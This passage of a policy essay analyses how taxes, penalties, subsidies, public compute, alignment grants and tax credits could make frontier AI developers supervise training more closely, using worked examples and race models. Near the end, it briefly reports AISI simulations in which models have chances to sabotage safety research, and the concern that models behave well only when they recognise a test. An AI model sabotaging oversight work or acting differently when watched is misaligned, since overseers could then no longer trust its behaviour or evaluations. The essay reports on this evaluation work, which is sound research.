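A government could also combine a crude tax with a subsidy. Fullerton and Mohr show that taxing output and subsidising the cleaner method can match a Pigouvian tax when nobody can measure pollution directly. In one of their computer models, the combination had more than three times the benefit of the subsidy alone. For AI, a small tax on all compute could pay for a subsidy on supervision. If the developer in the example used 80 million chip-hours a year in total, a tax of 39 cents an hour would raise the $31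 million. The tax would discourage extra training while the subsidy rewarded supervision. Someone would still have to check what counted as supervision.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

Most recent proposals to tax AI have aims other than reducing risk. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology firms finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Irwin (2026) recommends taxing tokens, mainly because governments could lose revenue if AI replaces workers. A developer would pay the same under any of these measures, however closely it supervised training.

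Yonathan Arbel and Mirit Eyal-Cohen have come closest to proposing a tax on unsafe development. The summary of Arbel (2025) in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* describes corrective taxes and surcharges on AI that endangers public safety, alongside credits for safety research. The 2026 article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel relies more on rewards: a research credit, incentives for customers who buy safer products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers. This rule works partly like a tax, but a developer can lose no more than the benefits it received.

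In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, suggests using tax incentives against problems such as invented facts and copyright infringement. These are far more frequent than catastrophes, so an official could at least count them.

Politics may favour either instrument. Arbel considers rewards more realistic in the United States because they don't require politicians to restrict American companies. But Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while most other laws need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

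### Can anyone set the rate?

The usual objection to a tax on catastrophic risk is that nobody can estimate the probability well enough. Faivre and Cen themselves call such estimates "inherently speculative". The right tax rate also depends on values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much present consumption society should give up to avoid extinction. In the model, that share is substantial even when the long-run risk stays almost negligible. Its size depends heavily on how quickly AI makes the economy grow and how much people value the future, so two competent officials could defend very different tax rates.

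A mandate doesn't avoid this difficulty. Weitzman points out that choosing the right price takes the same information as choosing the right quantity. An official who orders developers to spend $60 million on supervision has implicitly judged that the supervision prevents at least $60 million of harm.

The estimate also doesn't have to be very accurate. In the invented case, closer supervision must reduce the developer's tax by at least $30 million. At 70% of a $10 billion loss, that requires the assessor to estimate that supervision cuts the yearly risk by at least about 0.43 percentage points. The true figure is 1 point, so an assessor who underestimated the benefit by half would still lead the developer to the right choice. But experts can disagree about AI risk by much more than a factor of two. An overestimate could also push the developer into a fourth step that isn't worth taking, or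 force it to close.

Financial markets could provide a second estimate of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but cost them their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest investors demand roughly indicates how likely they think the disaster is. Investors would have no better record of past AI catastrophes than the government has, but they would lose their own money if they were careless.

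Baumol and Oates (1971) doubted that regulators could find the ideal tax even for ordinary pollution. A government could base the tax on current damage and adjust it as firms respond, but they warned that it might never reach the ideal rate. They proposed choosing an acceptable standard instead and raising the charge until polluters met it. For AI, the standard could be a level of supervision, such as expert review and monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and the charge could apply to every chip-hour that lacked it. In the example, the missing $30 million spread over 8 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning comes to $3.75 an hour, more than half the price of the computing itself. A government could start lower and raise the charge each year until developers complied. It would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it would have to decide how much supervision is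 enough.

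## Do subsidies and penalties still work when developers are racing?

A developer's cost of closer supervision depends partly on its rivals. In the worked example, delay accounts for $40 million of the $60 million yearly cost, and a delay hurts most when a competitor does not slow down too. Rewards and penalties can still change what racing developers do, but they may have to be much larger, and a payment to one developer can end up helping a less careful one.

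### Two developers, one table

Suppose two developers, A and B, both face the costs in the worked example, and the $40 million cost of delay is entirely profit lost to a rival that isn't delayed. If both supervise closely, both are delayed by ten days and neither takes customers from the other. Labour, compute and weaker performance cost each developer $20 million, but each saves $30 million in accident losses and comes out $10 million ahead. If only A supervises closely, it also loses $40 million of profit to B.

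| Change in yearly profit, $ million | B supervises closely | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A supervises closely | A +10, B +10 | A −30, B +40 |
| A does not | A +40, B −30 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns $30 million more by not supervising closely, and the same is true of B. So neither supervises closely, although both would be better off if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

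Now suppose the government either pays $31 million to each developer that supervises closely or charges $31 million to each one that doesn't.

| Who supervises closely | No incentive | Reward of $31 million | Penalty of $31 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | A +10, B +10 | A +41, B +41 | A +10, B +10 |
| Only A | A −30, B +40 | A +1, B +40 | A −30, B +9 |
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A −31, B −31 |

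Under either policy, each developer is $1 million better off supervising closely, whatever its rival does. The reward costs the government $62 million a year. The penalty raises no money because both developers comply, and it leaves each $10 million better off than with no policy. A developer might therefore welcome a penalty that also binds its rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the related point that a developer may deliberately seek an incentive for itself as a way to commit to acting responsibly.

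The incentive has to grow with the value of a lead. If a ten-day lead were worth $400 million, each developer would need a reward or penalty of more than $390 million, and $31 million would not change either developer's decision. A rule that delayed both developers equally would still leave each $10 million better off.

If the government pays only A, then A supervises closely and B collects the $40 million. A's expected accident losses fall by $100 million a year, as before. But B now has more customers and more money for training. If that raised B's expected losses from $200 million to $300 million, it would cancel the benefit.

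Rewarding a developer for safety can also free up money for it to spend on speed. A developer that had already planned to supervise closely could spend its $31 million reward on about 4.5 million more chip-hours at the earlier price of $6.88, over half of what it uses for reinforcement learning in the example. This matters less for a company that can raise all the capital it wants, since it should already be buying all the training that is profitable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must split scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts spending towards speed and raises the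 risk.

### When does dearer compute make AI safer?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* studies a race in which developers buy compute and the government can influence its price. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety, according to two formulas:

performance = constant × (compute for performance)^β

safety = constant × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponents are elasticities. A 1% increase in a developer's safety compute raises its safety by about α%, and a 1% increase in its performance compute raises its performance by about β%. Each 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about θ%, so a high θ means that more capable models are much harder to keep safe.

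A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. "Safety" is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, which wipes out the prize and imposes a loss on every developer. The developers choose at the same time, and a computer program searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

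For identical developers, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The condition is reversed in the paper's introduction, but the formal claim and derivation give this version.) When compute is more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If each developer then halves both uses, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41% when θ is 2, because the loss of safety work matters less than the fall in performance. When θ is 0.5, the odds drop by 16%.

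So making compute cheaper for everyone would reduce safety if capable models are hard enough to control. Under the same condition, a flat compute tax may increase safety in a race by holding back every developer's performance, even though, as noted earlier, it also makes supervision more expensive.

If a government can charge developers different prices for compute, it can bring the probability of a safe outcome as close to 100% as it likes by making compute cheap enough for one developer and none of its rivals. This works as long as the developers would lose something in a disaster. Unless θ is low, a small discount makes a safe outcome less likely, for much the same reason that cheaper compute for everyone does. With a large enough discount, the rivals can barely compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety.

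This result depends on a prize of fixed size. According to the paper, it no longer strictly holds if developers value better performance even without competition, and real developers surely do, since customers pay more for better models. The policy would also be expensive. The developer in the worked example uses 80 million chip-hours a year, which would cost about $550 million at $6.88 each, and it would want more as the price fell. The government would also be creating something close to a monopoly.

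With more modest subsidies, it is hard to know which developer to subsidise. If θ is fairly high, subsidising the developer that gets more performance from its compute is better than subsidising its weaker rival, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. In the paper's example, when θ is higher still, subsidising nobody is best.

Whether to subsidise the more cautious developer depends partly on why it is more cautious. Subsidising it works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes that safety is far easier to achieve. But if the developer is more cautious because it expects greater losses from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the rival. Subsidising the cautious developer pushes the rival to reduce safety to keep up, while subsidising the rival eases that pressure and leads the cautious developer to give up only a little safety. These findings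 come from computer runs at a limited number of test values, not mathematical proofs.

### Speeding up the careful or slowing down the careless

Rewards and penalties can also change how fast developers move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, simulate 100 developers who race in pairs. In each round, a developer either plays safe and advances one step at a cost of 1, or plays unsafe and advances 1.5 steps at no cost. Each pair shares a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to speed. Two safe developers therefore earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one plays safe, it earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4. The first to complete 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000, which is far larger than the other payments, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, developers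 copy whichever strategy earns more.

The outcome depends on the probability of disaster:

- **Below 33%**, unsafe development spreads, and it also pays developers better as a group. An unsafe race takes two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much per round, which makes up for the risk as long as the winner keeps it at least 67% of the time.
- **Between 33% and 78%**, developers would earn more if they all played safe, but unsafe development still spreads, because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize.
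- **Above 78%**, the risk is high enough that safe development spreads without any incentive.

Only the middle range needs an incentive, and there the careful developers provide it themselves, for example by reporting a rival's misconduct or sharing staff and knowledge with each other.

A penalty slows down an unsafe rival but also slows the punisher. It reduces unsafe development in the middle range even when both lose the same amount of speed. A penalty that stops the rival completely lets safe development prevail throughout that range, but if it slows the punisher just as much, neither ever finishes. Below 33%, a penalty that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the developers as a group, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

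A reward speeds up another safe developer, and helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If it adds 3 steps per round for the recipient and slows the giver by 1.5, developers who give rewards have an advantage over unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44%, compared with 78% for safe developers who give none. The few developers who keep giving rewards help safe development spread, but most don't because those who accept help without giving any do better. A government that paid for the reward would avoid this problem. Rewards also don't discourage useful risk-taking when the risk is low. The study concludes that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that penalties can work better when it is known to be high.

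This case for rewards rests on two assumptions that fit frontier AI badly. The first is that safe developers can't cause a disaster, so speeding them up does no harm. In the invented case, closer supervision only halves the risk, and a reward that led the developer to train more models could cancel much of that gain. The second is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, unsafe development would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 3% instead of 33%. Much of what the study counts as over-regulation would then be sensible caution.

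### Why do companies that buy a model value its safety?

Tsoy's model of a chatbot provider and its competing customers, such as travel agencies, gives more reason for optimism about competition. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and the agencies do further training on their own data before they compete for travellers. The more an agency uses the chatbot, the more accidents it has to pay for, so a safer chatbot lowers the cost of each sale.

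Lower costs also help an agency take travellers from the others, so the agencies generally invest more than would maximise their joint profit. For example, if five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a dollar off an agency's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry. If accident costs fell in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, each agency would use about 50% more data than would maximise joint profit.

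More competitors don't always bring more safety. Each new agency leaves the others with fewer sales, so they have less to gain from their own training. Total investment can fall as agencies enter, until there are enough of them to make more safety training worthwhile for the provider, whose work benefits them all.

In the model, an audit that enforces a minimum level of safety has no effect if the agencies already exceed it. A stricter minimum raises investment but reduces profits, and agencies may stop using the AI model. Higher fines for accidents also encourage investment at the companies' expense. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the public pays for them.

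The government also has to subsidise the right company. If the agencies do some safety training of their own, they cut it back by as much as the provider's training improves, so a small subsidy to the provider changes nothing overall, and subsidising the agencies works better. If the provider already does so much that the agencies do none, the subsidy should go to the provider.

This comparison overstates the case for audits, because Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with a working audit and large enough fines. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk and any race between developers. In a suggested extension with several providers, competition reduces their fees but doesn't change investment in safety, since no provider gains by being first. The results are therefore a better guide to rude or inaccurate chatbots than to the $10 billion accident in the invented case.

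### Which assumptions have been checked against data?

The models' results differ mainly because their assumptions differ about what a lead is worth and who bears the losses from an accident. Developers sacrifice safety for speed in models where the first to finish wins everything, but competition rewards safety in models where buyers bear those losses and can switch to another developer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers an extreme race in which three companies compete through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy the prize for all of them. The companies finish in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule that limits how much compute goes into making models more capable. Forcing every company to raise the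 share of its compute used for safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule lowers it to 4.1%.

If that is right, rewards for safety work achieve little unless they also slow the race. But Gan assumes that five times as much safety compute speeds up learning about safety by only about 60%, and rewards would look more effective if the return were higher. The 75% comes from a scenario and isn't an estimate of the actual risk.

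| Model | What a lead brings | Who pays for an accident | Support from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* | A better chance of a fixed prize | All developers | Experiments show that performance grows with compute roughly as assumed. There is much less evidence for safety, and no estimate of θ |
| Han and colleagues | The whole prize | The unsafe winner | An online experiment on the race, without rewards or penalties |
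| Tsoy | Nothing | Companies that buy the model | Accident costs follow a pattern from machine-learning research, but nobody has tested the results on market data |
| Gan | A better chance of a commercial prize | All developers | None, as the inputs come from a scenario |

Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month in April 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which every day of lead matters. But the freeze may only show that Anthropic could delay part of its work for a month without losing too much ground.

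The online experiment is a more direct test. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play the race in pairs, with the same payments per round as in the 2020 simulation. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead won 100 units but could lose everything. The chance of that loss rose with their share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

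Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people did not. People's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. When players were level, someone who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe if the rival had just played unsafe. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe play is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

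If developers copy one another in the same way, a change in one company's behaviour caused by an incentive could spread to its rivals, and paying only A would look less futile than it does in the table. But the players were members of the public making quick choices for small stakes, and Fernández Domingos and Han didn't test rewards for safe play or fines for unsafe play. Simulated players are a poor substitute for people. When Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, the models followed very different strategies, and they could recall the rules well but lose track of the state of the race.

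## What can public compute and research grants buy?

A government can pay a frontier developer directly for closer supervision, which in the invented case costs slightly more than $30 million a year. It can also give outside researchers money and computing power to develop better supervision methods, which any developer can use. The main public programmes of late 2026 support outside researchers, teachers and smaller companies, but none pays a frontier developer to supervise its own training more closely.

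### Public compute in Britain, the United States and Europe

Public compute is computing power that a government owns or pays for and allocates to chosen users. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers free time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips and will cost over £300 million across five to six years of service, including power and staff (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes a further £1 billion in funding to expand national capacity twentyfold by 2030.

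Safety was part of the original case for Isambard-AI. The UK government announced the machine shortly before it hosted the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wrote that safety and trustworthiness were therefore a priority for AIRR. Two later calls for projects did not name safety as a priority. The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) listed fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. The government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered 8 million chip-hours, with up to 1.4 million per project, for medicine, fusion energy, quantum technology and other sciences. A safety researcher might still have qualified under a broad heading such as "AI for scientific discovery".

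Companies can also get time on Isambard-AI through Sovereign AI, a government fund that invests in start-ups. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* puts the maximum award at 1 million chip-hours. Sovereign AI carries out due diligence on these companies and expects them to obey the law, including copyright law, but neither condition concerns how closely a company supervises training.

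The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers and teachers with computers, data and models that federal agencies, universities and companies provide. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that its pilot, which began in January 2024, reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The US National Science Foundation is now setting up a permanent operations centre, with $35 million over five years for a national portal, user support and coordination. NAIRR's goals include security, trust and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model). In the pilot, safety, reliability, security and privacy formed a single research theme, alongside others such as cancer treatment and manufacturing (University of Rhode Island, *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*).

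The European Union's AI Factories give researchers, start-ups and small companies time on supercomputers that the EU and its member states fund together. The largest of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. California has a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute, whose aims include safe and ethical AI. Under SB 53, a 2025 state law, a group would design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.

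### How long would a public machine need for a frontier training run?

Consider a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size above which SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. The biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger. Isambard-AI has a stated peak speed of 21 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second at 8-bit precision, which is low but usable for training. That figure appears to rely on sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips half the calculations and that developers rarely use in large training runs, so 10.5 × 10¹⁸ is a more realistic peak. If the run achieves 40% of that (an assumption), the machine needs

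10²⁶ ÷ (4.2 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 24 million seconds

or about 276 days, during which nobody else could use it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres, projected that Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026. The table counts each Isambard-AI or JUPITER chip as one H100 and assumes all three machines run equally efficiently. In practice, developers often divide a large site between several jobs.

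| Machine | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time for 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 276 days |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 63 days |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | 33 hours |

The difference in power is similar. Isambard-AI runs on less than 5 megawatts (MW), while Epoch estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 could draw about 946 MW. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

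The gap between public compute and the largest AI data centres will probably widen. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it grows twentyfold in about two and a half years. Britain announced in January 2025 that it would expand its public compute twentyfold by 2030.

The worked example is also small compared with Colossus 2. The developer in the example uses 8 million chip-hours a year for reinforcement learning, which is as much as the UK offered in its entire open access call, but Colossus 2 could supply that in about seven hours. A developer that trained on the scale of Colossus 2 would pay far more than $11 million for monitoring, and a public machine could cover only a small part of that cost.

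### Grants for oversight research

The largest public grant programme for this kind of work is probably the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The programme can also provide cloud computing credits and advice from AISI researchers.

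For comparison, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. But £27 million is only about $36 million, slightly more than it would take to change one developer's decision for one year in the invented case.

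The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, far more than the money could cover. One funded project, from the non-profit LawZero, has one part of an AI system propose hypotheses and another check them, in language that people can read. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT studies how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory shape its behaviour. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. Of these three projects, LawZero's is the closest to how developers supervise AI today.

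AISI also runs smaller schemes. Its Challenge Fund offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000, and an earlier programme supported 20 projects on risks to infrastructure and society, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. In February 2026 AISI promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer, but it later said on its website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

### Has any developer adopted the results?

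No frontier developer is known to have built a method from the Alignment Project into its training. This is weak evidence about the quality of the research, since AISI announced the first grants only in February 2026.

Earlier public work has had more time to spread. In 2025, AISI researchers sketched a safety case based on debate between two models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the sketch among the main research on safety cases for alignment, none of which had gone through formal peer review. There is no documented case of a frontier developer using debate or similar protocols in production.

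AISI and the developers have cooperated more visibly on testing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI tested four models, including an early, pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

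A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. AISI asked the models to tell its simulations apart from records of real use, and they did little better than chance, which makes the results more credible. However, AISI tried only a limited set of scenarios and was still concerned about models recognising tests.

AISI, the public institute, built its simulations on Petri, a testing tool that the developer, Anthropic, had released. Tests on a nearly finished model can reveal a fault, but the developer still has to correct it and keep it from returning in the next model.

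### Why a published method can lower every developer's costs

Any number of developers can use a published method, whereas an hour of expert review helps one developer once. In the worked example, a grant-funded method that halved the delay from closer supervision would lower a developer's yearly cost from $60 million to $40 million, and the incentive the developer needs from about $30 million to about $10 million. With five such developers, the total incentive would fall from $150 million a year to $50 million. If a method brought the cost below $30 million, no subsidy would be necessary.

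A published method is also open to every developer in a race, whereas a subsidy to one developer can help a less careful rival. Using the method still costs money, because each developer has to adapt it to its own models and check that it works at full scale. Some methods fail that check, as the AI agents' method for learning from weaker teachers reportedly did. Grants could pay for these trials as well as the original research, but a developer would have to be willing to take part.

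### Does public compute also speed up AI?

Most public compute programmes aim to help national industry and science, and some of the work they support will make AI more capable. Sovereign AI exists partly to help British start-ups compete with the world's best. In the race model discussed earlier, making compute cheaper for everyone reduces safety if capable models are hard enough to control.

Public machines are currently too small to advance frontier AI much through computing power alone. But research done on them could produce a better training algorithm, which can spread to every developer as easily as a better oversight method. Governments could reduce this risk by reserving chip-hours for oversight research, though some of that research, such as fixing faulty training tasks, may also make models more capable.

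### Can small machines study frontier problems?

Some failures may appear only in the most capable models, or only after days of autonomous work. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI, when it contributed to the Alignment Project, argued that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models. The figures for Colossus 2 and Isambard-AI support this claim, though OpenAI has an interest in making it.

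However, much oversight research needs far less computing. The automated researchers described earlier trained small models for about half an hour on one chip. AIRR's Gateway route offers up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, enough for about 20,000 such runs. The largest award in the 2026 call, 1.4 million chip-hours, is more than a sixth of the computing used for reinforcement learning in the worked example. That could support serious experiments on models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

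Small experiments help researchers find promising methods, but they are poor evidence that those methods work on a frontier model. To test that, outside researchers need access to a developer's models more than they need chips. AISI could study the reasoning of Anthropic's models because it had access to that reasoning. A larger supercomputer would not have let it study GPT-5's reasoning in the same way.

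### Would developers have paid for the research anyway?

Grants, like other subsidies, can pay for work that would have happened anyway. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. OpenAI said it would continue its own safety work and its money would not influence which projects AISI chose. But developers don't publish their total safety budgets, so outsiders can't check whether such contributions replace internal spending.

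Funding exploratory work in fields such as mathematics or economics reduces this risk, because companies are least likely to fund it themselves. OpenAI wanted outside teams to explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". AISI's Challenge Fund also asked for proposals that would not go ahead without its money, although applicants have an obvious reason to claim this.

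Governments could measure the effect of this support directly. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, so it could find out how many of the other 41 went ahead with other money. The AIRR open access call allows a better test, because its organisers can use a partial lottery to choose among good proposals when there isn't enough computing time for all of them. The lottery's winners and losers would differ only by chance, so any later difference in their research would show what the public compute had made possible.

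### What would a subsidy for closer supervision need?

Compute is an awkward way to subsidize supervision at a frontier developer. In the worked example, monitoring takes 1.6 million chip-hours, worth $11 million. If a government supplied exactly those hours and restricted them to monitoring, closer supervision would still cost the developer $49 million, well above the $30 million it saves. An award of about 4.5 million chip-hours, worth $31 million, would be large enough to make closer supervision worthwhile, but the developer could use the extra 2.9 million hours for ordinary training, enough to expand its reinforcement learning by more than a third.

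A package of $11 million in restricted compute and $20 million in cash would avoid this. The cash would compensate the developer for delays and expert labour. The developer would not have to account for its spending, as long as it supervised to the agreed level.

The public supercomputer Isambard-AI costs roughly £1.14 (about $1.50) per chip-hour if every chip runs continuously for five and a half years, compared with the market price of $6.88 used earlier. But a monitor like OpenAI's, which reads a model's internal activity, has to run next to the model, so the developer would have to either move its training to the public machine or run the monitor on its own chips.

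Few developers would want to put their most valuable model on a machine they share with universities, even though Isambard-AI's designers planned for threats such as corporate espionage. The government would therefore probably have to pay commercial prices for compute at the developer's own site. A public machine could still run work that doesn't have to happen during training, such as checking practice tasks in advance.

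The compute supply would also have to be reliable. The UK government's *AI open access call* allows its organisers to pause a project for urgent national work. A developer that lost its monitoring compute partway through a run would have to stop training or continue without supervision, so the contract should either guarantee that compute or require training to stop without it.

British law could limit the amount, because awards from AIRR must comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. The 2026 call capped compute as a share of a company's project costs. For experimental development, probably the category closest to commercial training, the cap was 45% for small companies and 35% for medium-sized ones. A small company with the costs in the invented case could receive at most $27 million, which is too little to change its decision. The published percentages did not cover large companies, so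 a programme for frontier developers would need its own rules.

Before it announces the subsidy, the government should record how closely each developer already supervises training, so that it pays only for improvements. It could pay after the work is done, as AISI's Challenge Fund does with monthly payments tied to milestones. It should offer the same terms to every frontier developer, so that no company loses ground to a rival by accepting. It could also require recipients to publish the methods they develop and the failures they find, except for details that would help an attacker. Other developers could then supervise more cheaply, and the government might pay them less the following year.

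## Could tax credits, prizes and purchase guarantees pay for safety work inside companies?

Public grants mostly reach outside researchers, but a tax credit can pay for work that developers do themselves. The company spends the money first and then subtracts a percentage of it from its tax bill, so officials don't have to choose projects in advance, though they must still decide what counts as safety work. A credit also applies only to spending, so it doesn't cover delay, the largest cost of closer supervision in the worked example.

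### What would qualify?

According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, AI developers spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. They propose a research credit that would reward only safety work. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed a 2025 draft, lists the work it would cover: research on making models behave as intended, tests of how well they withstand attack, methods for explaining their decisions, and staff training in secure design. Under the draft, the credit would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify, which would be refined as the field matures.

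According to a summary on Arbel's website, the IRS, the US tax authority, would draw on its experience with research credits, and companies would have to document their safety work in detail. Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge companies' claims.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% tax credit that would expire after ten years. It covers eight fields, some of which, such as alignment and fail-safe mechanisms, are close to training-time supervision. But a developer could also claim the credit for research on data privacy or fairness, without supervising its training any more closely. Claimants would have to publish their findings, except for details that could endanger security. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* suggests two ways to help developers that make losses and so owe no tax: making the credit refundable, so that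 the government pays it in cash, or letting companies sell it.

### What would a 25% credit do in the invented case?

A 25% credit on the full $60 million is worth $15 million a year, half of the $30 million shortfall. A 50% credit would be just enough to cover it.

A low credit rate achieves more than this suggests if the developer can choose a smaller amount of supervision. In the version of the case where supervision is bought in $20 million steps, the first step saves the developer $15 million, so any credit above 25% makes it worthwhile. A 30% credit would cost the government $6 million and prevent $50 million of expected loss. The second step requires a credit above 55%, and the third requires the 70% calculated earlier.

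However, these figures apply only if every cost qualifies. In the worked example, $40 million of the $60 million is profit lost to delay and $3 million is lost sales, and a company can't claim either as research spending. A 25% credit on the remaining $6 million of labour and $11 million of compute pays $4.25 million, and even a 100% credit would leave the developer $13 million short.

With the other costs unchanged, a 25% credit on labour and compute changes the developer's decision only if delay costs it between $10 million and $14.25 million a year. Below that range, the developer gains from closer supervision without any credit, and above it, the credit is too small to cover the loss.

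The formula's details can shrink the credit further. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require spending to rise every year, so a developer that raised its spending once and kept it there would receive nothing after the first year. In Haykel's example, a fictional developer with $40 million of qualifying spending gets $10 million of tax-exempt income. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, that exemption is worth $2.1 million, or about 5% of the spending, which is less than the headline rate.

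### The research credit that already exists

US developers can already claim a general research credit. Tax Notes Federal (2026) lists the four kinds of cost it covers: wages, supplies, some payments to outside researchers, and computer rental. Compute Law Blog sets out the simpler of two formulas, under which the credit is 14% of research spending above half the company's average for the previous three years. For the $17 million of labour and compute in the example, the credit would be about $2.4 million in the first year, falling to $1.2 million from the fourth year as the three-year average rose.

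Much of this spending may not qualify. The law excludes routine testing and inspection for quality control, which could rule out some of the everyday vetting of practice tasks. It also restricts claims for rented computers. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, a company can't claim for a machine if it is the "primary user", which fits badly with how AI developers rent computing.

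OpenAI wants the government to loosen that rule. This would make monitoring cheaper, but most of the support would go to ordinary training. The developer in the example spends $55 million on compute for reinforcement learning and $11 million on monitoring it, so a credit for all rented compute would give the training five times as much support as the monitoring.

### Why might a rich company respond?

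Arbel argues that a safety credit needs to influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips, but doesn't need to relieve a shortage of money. He cites OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it had pledged to safety as evidence that even a well-funded company may neglect this work.

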